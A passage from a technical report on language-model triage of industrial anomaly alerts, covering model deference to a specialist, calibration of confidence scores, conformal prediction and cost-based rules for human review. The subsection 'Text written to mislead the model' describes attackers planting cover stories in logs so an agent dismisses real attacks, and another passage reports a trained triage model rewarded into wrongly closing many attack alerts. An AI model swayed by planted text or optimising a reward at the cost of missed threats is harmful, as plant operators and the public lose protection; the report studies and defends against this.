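| | Specialist | Language models alone | Language models with specialist's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
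| Normal runs called faults | 56% | 5% | 10% |
| Fault runs diagnosed wrongly | 9% | 41% | 25% |

The language models removed most of the specialist's false alarms but misdiagnosed many more of the real faults. A misdiagnosis here could mean either calling a fault normal, which is a miss, or naming a different fault, which is not a miss but could send a technician to the wrong equipment.

Most of the extra errors came from ignoring the specialist's correct answers. The language model still gave a wrong answer after seeing the specialist's in 140 (47%) of the 295 cases where the specialist was right and the model alone was wrong. This share rose to 55% when Kim told the models to weigh both sources and not to defer automatically to either. It rose to 73% when he also reminded the models of their own earlier answer, although the position of the reminder in the prompt may have contributed.

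The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the 15 corrections available to it. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of its 58, but it also gave up most of its own correct answers when the specialist was wrong. Kim's prompt described the specialist's verdict as something other than physical evidence, which may have encouraged the models to discount it.

He also tested whether models mistake faulty bearings for healthy ones, using vibration data from three public datasets. The models received either a general summary of the vibrations or one that added physical information, such as the frequencies that particular kinds of damage produce.

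| Bearing data | Faulty called healthy: general | Faulty called healthy: physical | Healthy called faulty: general | Healthy called faulty: physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU | 11.1% | 6.9% | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Paderborn | 18.8% | 0.2% | 88.1% | 94.8% |
| XJTU-SY | 48.3% | 0.6% | 26.1% | 87.5% |

On XJTU-SY, the models missed almost no faults when given the physical information, mainly because they then called nearly everything faulty. Overall accuracy barely changed. False alarms also increased on the other two datasets, but those increases could have been due to chance. An engineer who rewrites a prompt may therefore be moving the alarm threshold without realising it, and should measure both missed faults and false alarms after each change.

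A model that detects a real anomaly may still give the wrong cause. *Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Explainable Root Cause Analysis in Automotive HiL Validation* (2026) cites work on the Tennessee Eastman plant showing that the variables furthest from normal are often symptoms of the fault, not its cause. If an inlet valve sticks, for example, the largest deviation may be in a tank downstream. An explanation that starts from the sensor with the largest deviation can therefore be wrong, even if it is fluent and detailed.

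Such an error can have physical consequences. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, let Claude Sonnet 5 adjust the same simulated plant. With its reasoning limited, the model blamed a sticking valve when the real problem was the composition of the incoming material, and the plant tripped. With more reasoning, it diagnosed the same episode correctly. This single pair of runs can't show how often extra reasoning prevents such mistakes. In Kim's tests, more reasoning made the models more accurate on their own but did not clearly improve how they used the specialist's advice.

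### Text written to mislead the model

An agent that reads work orders, equipment names or network logs may also read text written by an attacker. The attacker can use this text to give an innocent reason for suspicious activity, so that the agent dismisses the alert. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the model dismissed more attacks when they came with cover stories, even though it had been instructed to treat every field as untrusted.

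The study tested two defences. The first let the model close an alert only if it reported high confidence and the detectors' combined risk score was not too high. This recovered about a third of the lost attacks, but an attacker who adapted the cover story could still defeat it. The second used a fixed policy to send the highest-risk alerts directly to human analysts before the model received any alerts.

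The second defence sent 80% of the detected attacks to analysts regardless of what the model concluded. The model decided the other 25 and missed none, and an adaptive attacker failed in all 7 attempts. But seven attempts are too few to rule out a success rate of one in three, and the model missed four attacks in three new simulations. The defence also can't help with attacks that the detectors miss. The whole system caught 61% of attacks in the first simulations and 17% of attack types that its designers had not used for tuning.

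Another option is to restrict what the model reads. The Modbus system that Kong and colleagues tested reduces each message to six short codes, which leaves little room for a false explanation. But this also excludes the work orders and logs that could explain an alert.

### Can a language model recover what the detector misses?

A language model may catch faults that the detector misses because it can read more than the detector does. A slow leak may not show up in any one minute's data but be clear from the daily flow totals, a technician's note and a complaint about low pressure. A model that only triages alerts would not find this leak if the detector never flagged it, so the model also has to check the plant when there is no alert, for example every hour.

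Alhazmi provides some support. His software called the model when an alarm sounded and also at regular intervals, and gave it trends, the time left before each limit was reached, and the gaps between measured and expected behaviour. The model named the correct cause in all 15 dangerous episodes, while a fixed table of rules given the same information was right in 2. The model chose from a list of 12 causes, and a correct answer at any point in an episode counted. The test shows that the model can diagnose known kinds of fault, but not that it would notice one that the alarms had missed.

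In Kim's results, accuracy would rise from 83.3% to 92.8% if someone could always pick the right answer from the specialist and the language model, but nearly all of that gain comes from correcting false alarms. Of the 99 cases that only the language model got right, 94 were normal runs that the specialist had called faults. The specialist misdiagnosed 11 runs with real faults. Each of the seven language models also diagnosed those runs, and 5 of their 77 diagnoses were correct.

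More context can also help without a language model. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, ordinary software linked weak signals from related people and devices. This raised recall on attacks spanning several systems from 62% to 81%, within the same limit of ten false alarms a day. A similar program in a plant might combine small errors from neighbouring pumps and meters.

A language model could still reduce misses indirectly. If it removes most false alerts, engineers can lower the detector's threshold and catch more anomalies. If triage kept 95% of true alerts, the example plant's detector would need 94.7% recall to bring overall recall back to 90%. Suppose a lower threshold gave the detector 97% recall and a 3% false-positive rate. After triage, the plant would catch 92% of anomalies, and the operator would see 4.3 false alerts a day instead of the original 14.4. If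 triage instead kept only 69% of true alerts, the best rate in the office-security experiment, the plant would catch 67% of anomalies. The plant has to check a sample of the alerts the model dismissed to know which case applies.

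## What does a confidence score tell the operator?

Alerts and verdicts often come with a number, such as "anomaly, 0.97" or "false alarm, 90% confident". The operator will probably read it as the chance that the alert or verdict is right. Most of these numbers measure something else, and the rest can be read that way only if someone has checked them against known outcomes.

### Five numbers that go by the name of confidence

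When a detector flags a tank level and a language model classifies the alert as real, the operator's screen could show at least five different numbers.

| Number | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly score, e.g. 4.0 | The gap between readings and prediction | How unusual the readings are |
| Classifier's probability, e.g. 0.97 | A model trained on labelled examples, with its output squeezed into the range 0 to 1 | How closely the case resembles the anomalies in the training data |
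| Token probability, e.g. 0.88 | The language model's internal odds for the word "real" just before writing it | How likely that word was as the next piece of text |
| Stated confidence, e.g. 90% | A number the language model writes on request | What the model writes when asked |
| Agreement, e.g. 8 out of 10 | The same question, put to the model ten times | How stable the answer is |

Commercial models often don't provide token probabilities, but any model can generate a percentage. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that this percentage is just more generated text. On this view, the model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often confident statements are correct. Measuring agreement between repeated answers requires several calls per alert, and the model can make the same mistake each time. Agreement is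 also uninformative when engineers set the model's randomness to zero, because the answers will be nearly identical however hard the case is.

Some systems report several of these numbers together. *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells* (2026) expresses confidence as both a classifier's probability and a Mahalanobis score. A value of 0.9 suggests a near-certain fault if it is the probability, but ordinary readings if it is the Mahalanobis distance.

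Kong and colleagues stored the confidence score that GPT-4o gave with each Modbus verdict, but never calibrated it or used it to choose the label. When they removed the fields that GPT-4o had cited, the score fell by 0.162 on average, and it fell further the more fields they removed. This shows that the score depends on the message, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o is right nine times in ten when it gives a score of 0.9.

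### Calibration and how to measure it

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of being right. Of all the verdicts given with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. To check this, an engineer collects verdicts whose outcomes are known, sorts them into bins by confidence and compares the two figures in each bin. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE):

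ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b |

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. Here is the calculation for 200 invented verdicts.

| Average confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap (points) | Gap × share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 65% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 0 | 0.0 |
| 75% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 5 | 1.0 |
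| 85% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 80 | 64 | 80% | 15 | 6.0 |
| All | 200 | 147 | 73.5% | | 9.5 |

The ECE is 9.5 percentage points, usually written 0.095. Most of it comes from the top bin, where an operator who relied on the scores would expect four mistakes in 80 verdicts and get 16. The formula doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so researchers often report overconfidence separately. Here the average confidence is 82%, 8.5 points above the share of verdicts that were right. The ECE also changes with the number of bins.

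A useless confidence score can have an ECE of zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that always reports its own overall accuracy. In the example plant, 99.1% of alerts are false, so a program that dismissed every alert with "99.1% confident" would be perfectly calibrated but miss every real anomaly. The Brier score, another common measure, averages the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It usually penalises a confidence score that can't separate right answers from wrong ones, but this program would get 0.009, close to the perfect score of 0, because real alerts are so rare.

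In *Too Sure to Be Safe*, Li, Wang and Lu (2026) measured how confident detectors are when they are wrong, using detectors trained on labelled supercomputer logs, some of them based on language models. In one experiment, accuracy stayed above 99.9% and the expected calibration error (ECE) was tiny, but average confidence in the wrong verdicts rose from 0.90 to nearly 0.99 as the models got larger. Detectors often had confidence above 0.9 when they missed an anomaly, and noticeably less when they raised a false alarm.

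If a model assigns high confidence to its errors, an operator who rechecks only the low-confidence "normal" verdicts will find few of the missed anomalies. The model may still be well calibrated. If it is right 999 times in 1,000, it may reasonably assign 99.9% confidence to every verdict, including the wrong one.

### From an alert to a probability

The chance that an alert is real depends on how common anomalies are and how strong the evidence is. Bayes' rule has a form that keeps the two apart:

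odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence appears when there is an anomaly than when there isn't. For an alert in the example plant, it is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. One anomalous minute in 10,000 means odds of 1 to 9,999. Multiplying those odds by 90 gives 90 to 9,999 after an alert, or about 1 to 111, which is the same 0.9% probability as before.

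Further evidence multiplies the odds again. Suppose a second level sensor on a separate connection also shows a strange drop, and such drops are ten times as common during real anomalies as during false alerts. The odds become 900 to 9,999, a probability of 8.3%. For a query to the historian that fed the detector, the ratio may be close to 1, which would leave the odds almost unchanged.

The formula can also be used to check an agent's stated confidence. Stated confidence of 90% that an alert is real means odds of 9 to 1. To reach those odds from starting odds of 1 to 111, the agent needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. An empty maintenance log is much weaker evidence than that. In the Sherlock power-grid data, harmless events caused about a third of one detector's false alarms. If a log recorded every such event, finding nothing in it would rule out that third and multiply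 the odds by only 1.5. An agent can't do this calculation unless someone tells it the base rate.

A ratio of 90 also applies equally to every alert, although a score of 8.0 is stronger evidence than 4.0. With enough data, an engineer can estimate a separate ratio for each score. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) did this for computer-intrusion alerts that a rule-based system had graded from 0 to 5. The grades ranked a random intrusion above a random normal event only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Converting such grades into probabilities can't add information they lack, and the researchers had to alter the scores artificially to demonstrate a useful curve.

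### Recalibration and its appetite for labels

If a plant has labelled alerts, an engineer can fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities. The best-known method, Platt scaling, uses an S-shaped curve:

P(real) = 1 / (1 + exp(A × s + B))

where s is the score. The engineer chooses A and B to fit labelled cases that the detector didn't train on. Suppose the fit gives A = −1.2 and B = 9.5. A score of 4.0 then becomes 0.9%, and a score of 8.0 becomes about 52%.

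Isotonic regression replaces the S-shaped curve with a step function that never decreases as the score rises. If 2% of alerts scoring between 4 and 5 were real but only 1% of those between 5 and 6, it would merge the two groups and give them the same probability. Because it can fit more shapes than Platt scaling, it needs more data. *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017), a study of loan defaults, notes that isotonic regression does better than Platt scaling only when there is enough data to avoid overfitting. For neural networks, engineers often use temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities. Dividing by 2 turns a confidence of 99% into 91%.

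In the example plant, the detector raises about 47 true alerts a year. These might be enough for a rough curve if they came from separate faults. But if each anomaly lasted an hour, all 47 might come from one fault, and the curve might describe only that fault. Alerts that somebody dismissed without investigation also lack labels, because nobody knows which were real.

Engineers sometimes compensate for the rarity of real alerts by training on equal numbers of real and false ones. Because the classifier then starts from even odds, a score of 90% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. At the plant's actual odds of 1 real alert to 111 false ones, the same score means a 7.5% probability that the alert is real. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) examines the limits of Platt scaling in this situation and compares four versions of it with an analytical correction.

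Li and colleagues reported average confidence in wrong verdicts on four supercomputer log datasets, in which between 0.49% and 32% of the entries were anomalous. The standard methods helped little, even with labels.

| Detector and dataset | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralLog, BGL | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.509 |
| GPT-2, BGL | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.566 |
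| GPT-2, Liberty | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.590 |
| LightLog, BGL | 0.829 | 0.983 | 0.702 |

Temperature scaling made LightLog more confident in its mistakes. The method in the last column compares the detector's internal state with the states that accompanied correct verdicts, and moves the confidence towards 0.5 if they differ. In a choice between two labels, 0.5 is the lowest confidence a detector can have in its own verdict, so these results are close to the best possible. But the method assigns that 0.5 without measuring how often such verdicts are right, so the operator should treat it as a warning to check, not as an even chance of a fault.

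### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids the shortage of labelled anomalies by using only normal data. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, explain the basic version. The engineer trains the detector on some of the normal data and runs it on the rest to collect n reference scores. For each new score, the software calculates

p = (number of reference scores at least as high + 1) / (n + 1)

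Suppose the tank's detector has 999 reference scores, and four of them are 4.0 or higher. A new score of 4.0 then has a p-value of 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the plant raises an alert whenever p is 0.01 or less, a new normal window has at most a 1% chance of triggering one. This guarantee holds for any detector and any finite number of reference scores, but a poor detector misses more anomalies.

A p-value of 0.005 means that about five normal windows in 1,000 score this high, not that the alert has a 0.5% chance of being false. Even if the example plant's detector flagged exactly the guaranteed 1% of normal windows, 99.1% of its alerts would be false. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) converts a score into the share of harmless cases that would score as high, and distinguishes this share from the probability that a case with that score is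 malicious.

A further step, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, aims to keep the share of alerts that are false within a chosen limit, α. The software sorts the m p-values in a batch from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most k × α / m, and flags the first k cases. Hennhöfer and colleagues set α at 20% in an example on the public Shuttle dataset, where 18% of the alerts were false and the detector found 99% of the anomalies.

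Rare anomalies make this much harder. If the example plant processed one day at a time, with 1,440 decisions and a limit of 10%, a lone anomalous minute would need a p-value below about 0.00007. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of normal reference scores, so the plant would need at least 14,399 scores, or ten days of one-minute data. The limit also applies only to the average over batches. Every alert on a day without anomalies is false, so the limit allows alerts on at most one such day in ten, on average. Over 100 days, the plant could have false alarms on about 9 of the 86 days without an anomaly and at most 14 real alerts, so more than a third of the alerts could be false despite the 10% limit. Processing a day at a time would also delay the alerts. Versions that decide minute by minute exist, but Hennhöfer and colleagues describe them as more conservative.

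All these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the reference windows and a new normal window could be swapped without any statistical difference. Plant data violate this assumption because successive minutes resemble each other and operating conditions change. If a stronger pump pushes normal scores above most of the reference scores, the p-values may stay tiny for as long as the pump runs. In the SWaT retest by Shi and colleagues, an outdated reference led up to 80% of normal moments to cross a threshold meant for 1%.

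They also tried ranking each new error against those from a recent 12-hour window. This follows drift, but errors from a long attack again become part of the reference data. Statisticians have developed conformal methods for data that aren't exchangeable, with exact guarantees in some settings and approximate ones in others.

The guarantee covers only normal data, so it doesn't limit how many attacks the detector misses. An attacker who replays yesterday's readings will produce ordinary p-values, and one who can alter readings while engineers collect the reference scores can make later attacks look normal. Conformal methods can also limit misses, as *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) does for camera-based fire alarms. But that requires labelled fires that resemble future ones, whereas an intruder can choose an attack unlike any in the records.

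### How well calibrated are current language models?

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, looking up words in well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Each model had to choose one of four answers and write the probability that it was right. A human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute for each.

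| | Right | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar accuracy, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's expected calibration error (ECE) was twice as large. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst of all, was among the most recent Google models in the test. A plant that switches to a newer or cheaper model therefore has to measure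 calibration again.

How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy depends as much on the difficulty of the question as on the model. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, with most of the analysis fixed in advance. On average, the models gave their preferred answer 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

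To vary only the difficulty, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. For the one-year range, the models' stated chance averaged 34.2%, but the true figure, based on official life tables, was 9.6%. Across the whole task, models that reason before answering did much better, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. GPT-4o, the model in the Modbus study, had an ECE of 0.085.

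One of the six sets resembles triage more closely because the models rated answers supplied to them instead of answering questions themselves. About half of these answers were made up, and the models tended to be too confident that they were right. An agent that judges a detector's alert has a similar task, though the evidence is quite different and far fewer than half of alerts are real.

A plant that runs a small model on its own server to keep its data in-house may learn even less from the model's stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. How evenly such a model spreads its token probabilities is a substantially better guide to whether its answer is right. The plant can read those probabilities when it runs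 the model locally, but a cloud service might not provide them.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it examined, but it was almost unrelated to the signal behind their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to follow the accuracy signal reduced the calibration error, but this also requires access to the model's inner workings. In older work cited by the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), stated confidence was more reliable than token probabilities for models trained on human feedback. Which of these two measures is better probably depends on the model, so an engineer should test both where possible.

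### Has anyone tested this on SCADA alerts?

No published study appears to have measured whether a language model's confidence is calibrated on SCADA alerts. Kong and colleagues stored a confidence score for each message and knew which messages were critical, so the expected calibration error (ECE) could be calculated from their records without a new experiment. However, their test data was full of attacks, so the result might not hold where critical messages are rare.

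The nearest industrial test is on vibrating machinery. Wu (2025), in *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture*, combined a conventional classifier with a language model that examined the measurements and charts. The dataset had 2,100 samples covering six faults and healthy operation, and Wu held back a tenth of them for the final test. Wu measured confidence as the share of repeated answers that agreed. The combined system was right 95.7% of the time, and temperature scaling reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.188 to 0.041.

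Wu describes the uncorrected system as overconfident, which conflicts with the first of those figures. With 95.7% of verdicts right, overconfidence could contribute at most 0.043 to the ECE, even if the system had been 100% sure every time. The rest of the error would have to come from underconfidence. In two worked cases, the language model wrote "85%" and the calibrated confidence was also 85.0%, so it is unclear which number the correction changed. Wu also calls the data simulated in one place and industrial in another. Recalibration may help with machine faults, as the result suggests, but the result needs to be replicated.

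Other papers study related problems. *Semantic Multi-Agent Intrusion Detection for IoT* (2026), on attacks against internet-connected devices, reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.041. The system's average confidence was 0.91 for correct verdicts and 0.73 for wrong ones, so a lower score gives some warning of an error, though 0.73 might still reassure an operator. *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019) applies Platt scaling to a classifier that predicts whether a power grid's operating condition is secure, rather than one that judges alerts. *GridAnchor* (2026) calculates conformal p-values for the claims that language-model agents exchange when managing a power grid, instead of relying on the agents' stated confidence.

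Calibration matters less if the operator only needs to know which alert to check first. In *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026), raising every confidence score by 15% worsened a confidence-based ranking of computer-security alerts by only 0.13%, because the order hardly changed. Random errors in the scores worsened it by 2.93%. An anomaly score may even rank cases better than calibrated uncertainty does. On CMAPSS, a dataset of simulated jet engines, *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) found the anomaly score far better for deciding when to call a language model.

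The plant needs its own record of scores, verdicts and outcomes to estimate the chance that an alert is real. That record must include a checked sample of dismissed alerts, and real anomalies will accumulate in it slowly. Meanwhile, the screen could show a count, such as "2 of the last 240 alerts like this were real", which would be more informative than an untested "90% confident".

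## When should a human review an alert?

A human should review an alert when the loss the review is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of the review. To set a threshold, a plant has to estimate how likely the alert is to be real, how likely the reviewer is to recognise a real one, and how much missing a real one would cost.

### The break-even point

Suppose nobody acts on an alert unless the operator reviews it. Let p be the chance that the alert is real, r the chance that she catches a real anomaly, L the cost of a miss and C the cost of the review. On average,

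cost without review = p × L

cost with review = C + p × (1 − r) × L

The second is smaller when

p × r × L > C, or p > C / (r × L)

Suppose a review costs $50, including the attention it takes from the rest of the plant, and the reviewer catches every real anomaly (r = 1). If a miss costs $5,000, she should review any alert with more than a 1% chance of being real. If a miss costs $500,000, the threshold is 0.01%.

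In the example plant, 0.9% of the detector's alerts are real. If a missed fault costs $5,000, reviewing every alert would cost slightly more than it saved. Triage by a language model helps because 7.9% of the alerts it passes on are real, compared with 0.05% of those it dismisses.

| Per year | Passed alerts | Dismissed alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 570 | 4,730 |
| Real | 44.9 | 2.4 |
| Cost of reviewing them all | $28,500 | $237,000 |
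| Loss prevented at $5,000 a miss | $225,000 | $12,000 |
| Loss prevented at $500,000 a miss | $22.5 million | $1.2 million |

The operator should review only the alerts the model passes on to her when a missed fault would do less harm, and every alert when it would do more. In the second case the model saves her no reviews, but it can still put the alerts most likely to be real faults first and explain them.

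L is the loss from missing this particular alert. If one fault sets off ten alerts and the reviewer investigates the second in time, missing the first causes no loss. Software should therefore group alerts that seem to share a cause and apply the rule to each group.

Operators also make mistakes. If the operator caught only half of the real anomalies she reviewed (r = 0.5), both thresholds would double, but neither decision would change. When a miss costs $500,000, reviewing the dismissed alerts would be worthwhile as long as she caught more than one real anomaly in five. Unnecessary shutdowns have a larger effect on the threshold. Suppose she stops the plant after 1% of the false alerts she reviews, at a cost of $20,000 each time. That adds about $200 to the average cost of a review and raises the threshold for a $500,000 miss to 0.05%, so reviewing the dismissed alerts would only just break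 even.

The rule changes if an alert triggers an automatic response unless somebody cancels it. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models such a system with a human reviewer who is right 90% of the time. As the share of alerts she can review rises from 12% to 100%, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection falls from 97.1% to 88.5% because she cancels some responses to real attacks. A plant therefore has to decide what happens to unreviewed alerts before it can judge how much human review helps.

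### Proving that dismissals are safe

A plant with $500,000 misses might still want to stop reviewing dismissed alerts. It would first have to show that fewer than 0.01% of them are real. Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the rule of three: if n independent checks find no errors, the true error rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. The plant would need

n = 3 / 0.0001 = 30,000 dismissals without a miss

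At 13 dismissals a day, this would take over six years and cost $1.5 million in reviews. If the reviews found a single miss, the plant would need to review about 47,000 dismissals, which would take ten years. If each miss cost $5,000, the plant would need only 300 reviews with no misses, which would take just over three weeks.

The long test also requires the plant, the detector and the language model to stay the same for six years. A new model version would restart the count. The model in the example would fail the test anyway, because about 15 of the 30,000 alerts it dismissed would be real faults.

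Engineers could get an answer in days instead of years by testing the model on known faults. If 0.9% of alerts before triage are real, the model can dismiss at most about 1% of the real ones to keep the error rate among dismissals at 0.01%. By the same rule of three, 300 recorded or simulated faults with no wrong dismissals would support that 1% limit. The result holds only if the test faults resemble the plant's future ones and the 0.9% is right.

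### Letting the model decline to decide

In selective prediction, the model decides only the cases where its confidence exceeds a set level and hands the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the model decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. The 200 invented verdicts from the calibration example give these figures.

| Confidence needed to decide | Coverage | Selective risk |
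|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 26.5% |
| 70% | 80% | 23.8% |
| 80% | 60% | 21.7% |
| 90% | 40% | 20.0% |

At the 90% level, the operator takes over 60% of the cases, yet the model is still wrong in a fifth of the rest. Its confidence is a poor guide to whether its verdict is right, so handing the low-confidence cases to the operator helps little.

Selective risk also counts both kinds of error, whereas in triage a wrong dismissal does the most harm. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* measured the trade-off between lost attacks and false alerts more directly. Its rule for closing alerts required a stated confidence of at least 0.9 and a low risk score. The rule cut the number of detected attacks lost from 17 to 11 out of 39 but raised false alerts from 2.7 to 7.3 a day. Over the day and a half measured, this meant about seven more false alerts for six more attacks caught.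 A plant would get many more false alerts for each extra attack caught, because attacks there are much rarer than in the simulated network, which had about 49 a day. The confidence requirement also had no effect on small models trained for the task, which stated 0.9 every time because every training example had contained that number.

Training can also set a review threshold that nobody chose. In the same experiments, a small model earned points for its decisions: 1 for closing a false alert, 0 for sending it to review, −1 for closing an attack and 0.5 for sending an attack to review. For an alert with chance p of being real,

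average points for closing = (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

average points for review = 0.5p

Under the points used in training, closing an alert scores higher than sending it for review whenever p, the probability that the alert is real, is below 0.4. These points make a miss only 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary review, whereas the worked example makes a miss 100 or 10,000 times as bad. After this training, the model wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of alerts about unfamiliar attack types, up from 36% before it. The points may not have caused the increase, and a fivefold penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results. Still, anyone buying a trained triage model should ask what its training rewarded.

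### Learning to defer

Selective prediction considers only the model's uncertainty. A related method, learning to defer, also considers whether the human is likely to do better. It estimates the review rule's r separately for each kind of case. If an operator can't interpret vibration charts, bearing alerts should go to a technician instead. If the model often mistakes tank cleaning for a leak, the operator should get leak alerts even when the model is confident, because she knows the shift plan.

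*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (2025) applied the method to computer-security alerts, with a system that also learns from analysts' feedback. On one public dataset, the system sent analysts 37% fewer cases than the comparison methods did and ranked critical alerts 13% to 16% more accurately. On a second dataset, its ranking was 60% to 67% more accurate. These are large gains, but tests on benchmark datasets can't show whether operators in a working control room would get them.

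Reviewers have limited time, so each alert handed over delays others. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, argue that earlier research overlooked practical conditions of this kind. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the burden of a handover as varying with the reviewers' current workload. It also addresses a second problem, which is that the system learns only from cases a person has reviewed. If the system never hands over alerts about a certain valve, it cannot learn from its mistakes on them.

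A plant like the example would also have very little data to learn from, with about 47 true alerts a year spread over many kinds of fault. Its engineers would have to write most of the handover rules themselves.

### Doubt and disagreement

An investigation that finds nothing is one sign of doubt that doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. Across the five methods that Tsegai and colleagues tested on office-network alerts, agents wrongly dismissed attack alerts 602 times. In 211 of those cases, their searches had returned no records. Sending every dismissal based on empty searches to a person would have recovered those 211 cases, or 35% of the missed attack alerts, but would also have added 937 harmless cases, about 18% of the harmless total, to that person's workload.

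Disagreement between methods was a better sign that a human should review an alert. The best single method missed 91 attack alerts, but at least one of the other four flagged 65 of them. Reviewing these disagreements would also have meant checking about 140 more harmless alerts out of 1,022. All five methods missed the other 26 attack alerts, so comparing their results would not have revealed them. The methods all used GPT-4.1, so a different model might have caught some of the 26.

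If the same rates applied in the example plant, a second opinion would divide the dismissed alerts like this:

| Dismissed alerts | Number a year | Real | A review pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another method disagrees | about 660 | 0.26% | $20,000 |
| All methods agree | about 4,070 | 0.02% | $300,000 |

The figures show how to use disagreement, but a plant would have to measure its own rates, because nearly all the attack alerts in the office test came from two rules about web-server errors.

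Engineers can also require stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on, because nobody may look at a dismissed alert again. Agents don't do this by themselves. With one common method, they averaged 0.92 successful searches before dismissing an alert and 1.24 before passing it on. The multi-agent system that Tsegai and colleagues designed requires positive evidence that the activity is harmless, or a sufficiently complete investigation, before dismissing an alert. For the tank, this could mean a work order for the valve test and a level that changes as expected from the test, rather than just a lack of evidence for a fault.

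### Tiers by consequence

A plant can sort equipment into a few tiers by the worst likely result of a missed fault and set a review rule for each tier, instead of estimating the costs for every alert separately. The break-even figures above give a rough set of rules for a waterworks.

| Cost of a miss | Example | What the operator reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Under $600 | A spare sensor drifts | A weekly summary |
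| $600 to $20,000 | A pump bearing wears out | Alerts the model passes |
| $20,000 to $300,000 | A large pump runs dry | Those, and dismissals that another method disputes |
| Over $300,000 | A main bursts and cuts off a town | Every alert |
| Injury or death | Chlorine leaks, or untreated water reaches homes | Every alert, whatever the model's confidence |

Suppose 10% of the example plant's alerts belong in the top two tiers, 20% in the middle one and the rest in the $600 to $20,000 tier. The operator would then review about three alerts a day, which would take half an hour at ten minutes each. Reviewing every alert would take nearly two and a half hours.

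Ordinary software should assign the tier from a fixed list before the language model receives the alert. Otherwise the model could misjudge the consequences, or an attacker's text could cause it to treat them as minor. This order can also save money. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, applying a fixed policy before the model instead of after it changed no decisions but avoided 19% of the model calls.

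The list shouldn't rely only on the sensor named in the alert, because the largest error may appear downstream of the fault. An alert about a harmless-looking flow reading belongs in the top tier if the reading could be the first sign of a chlorine problem.

### Time left to act

A review prevents nothing if it finishes too late. For a reading that is approaching a limit,

time left = distance to the limit / rate of change

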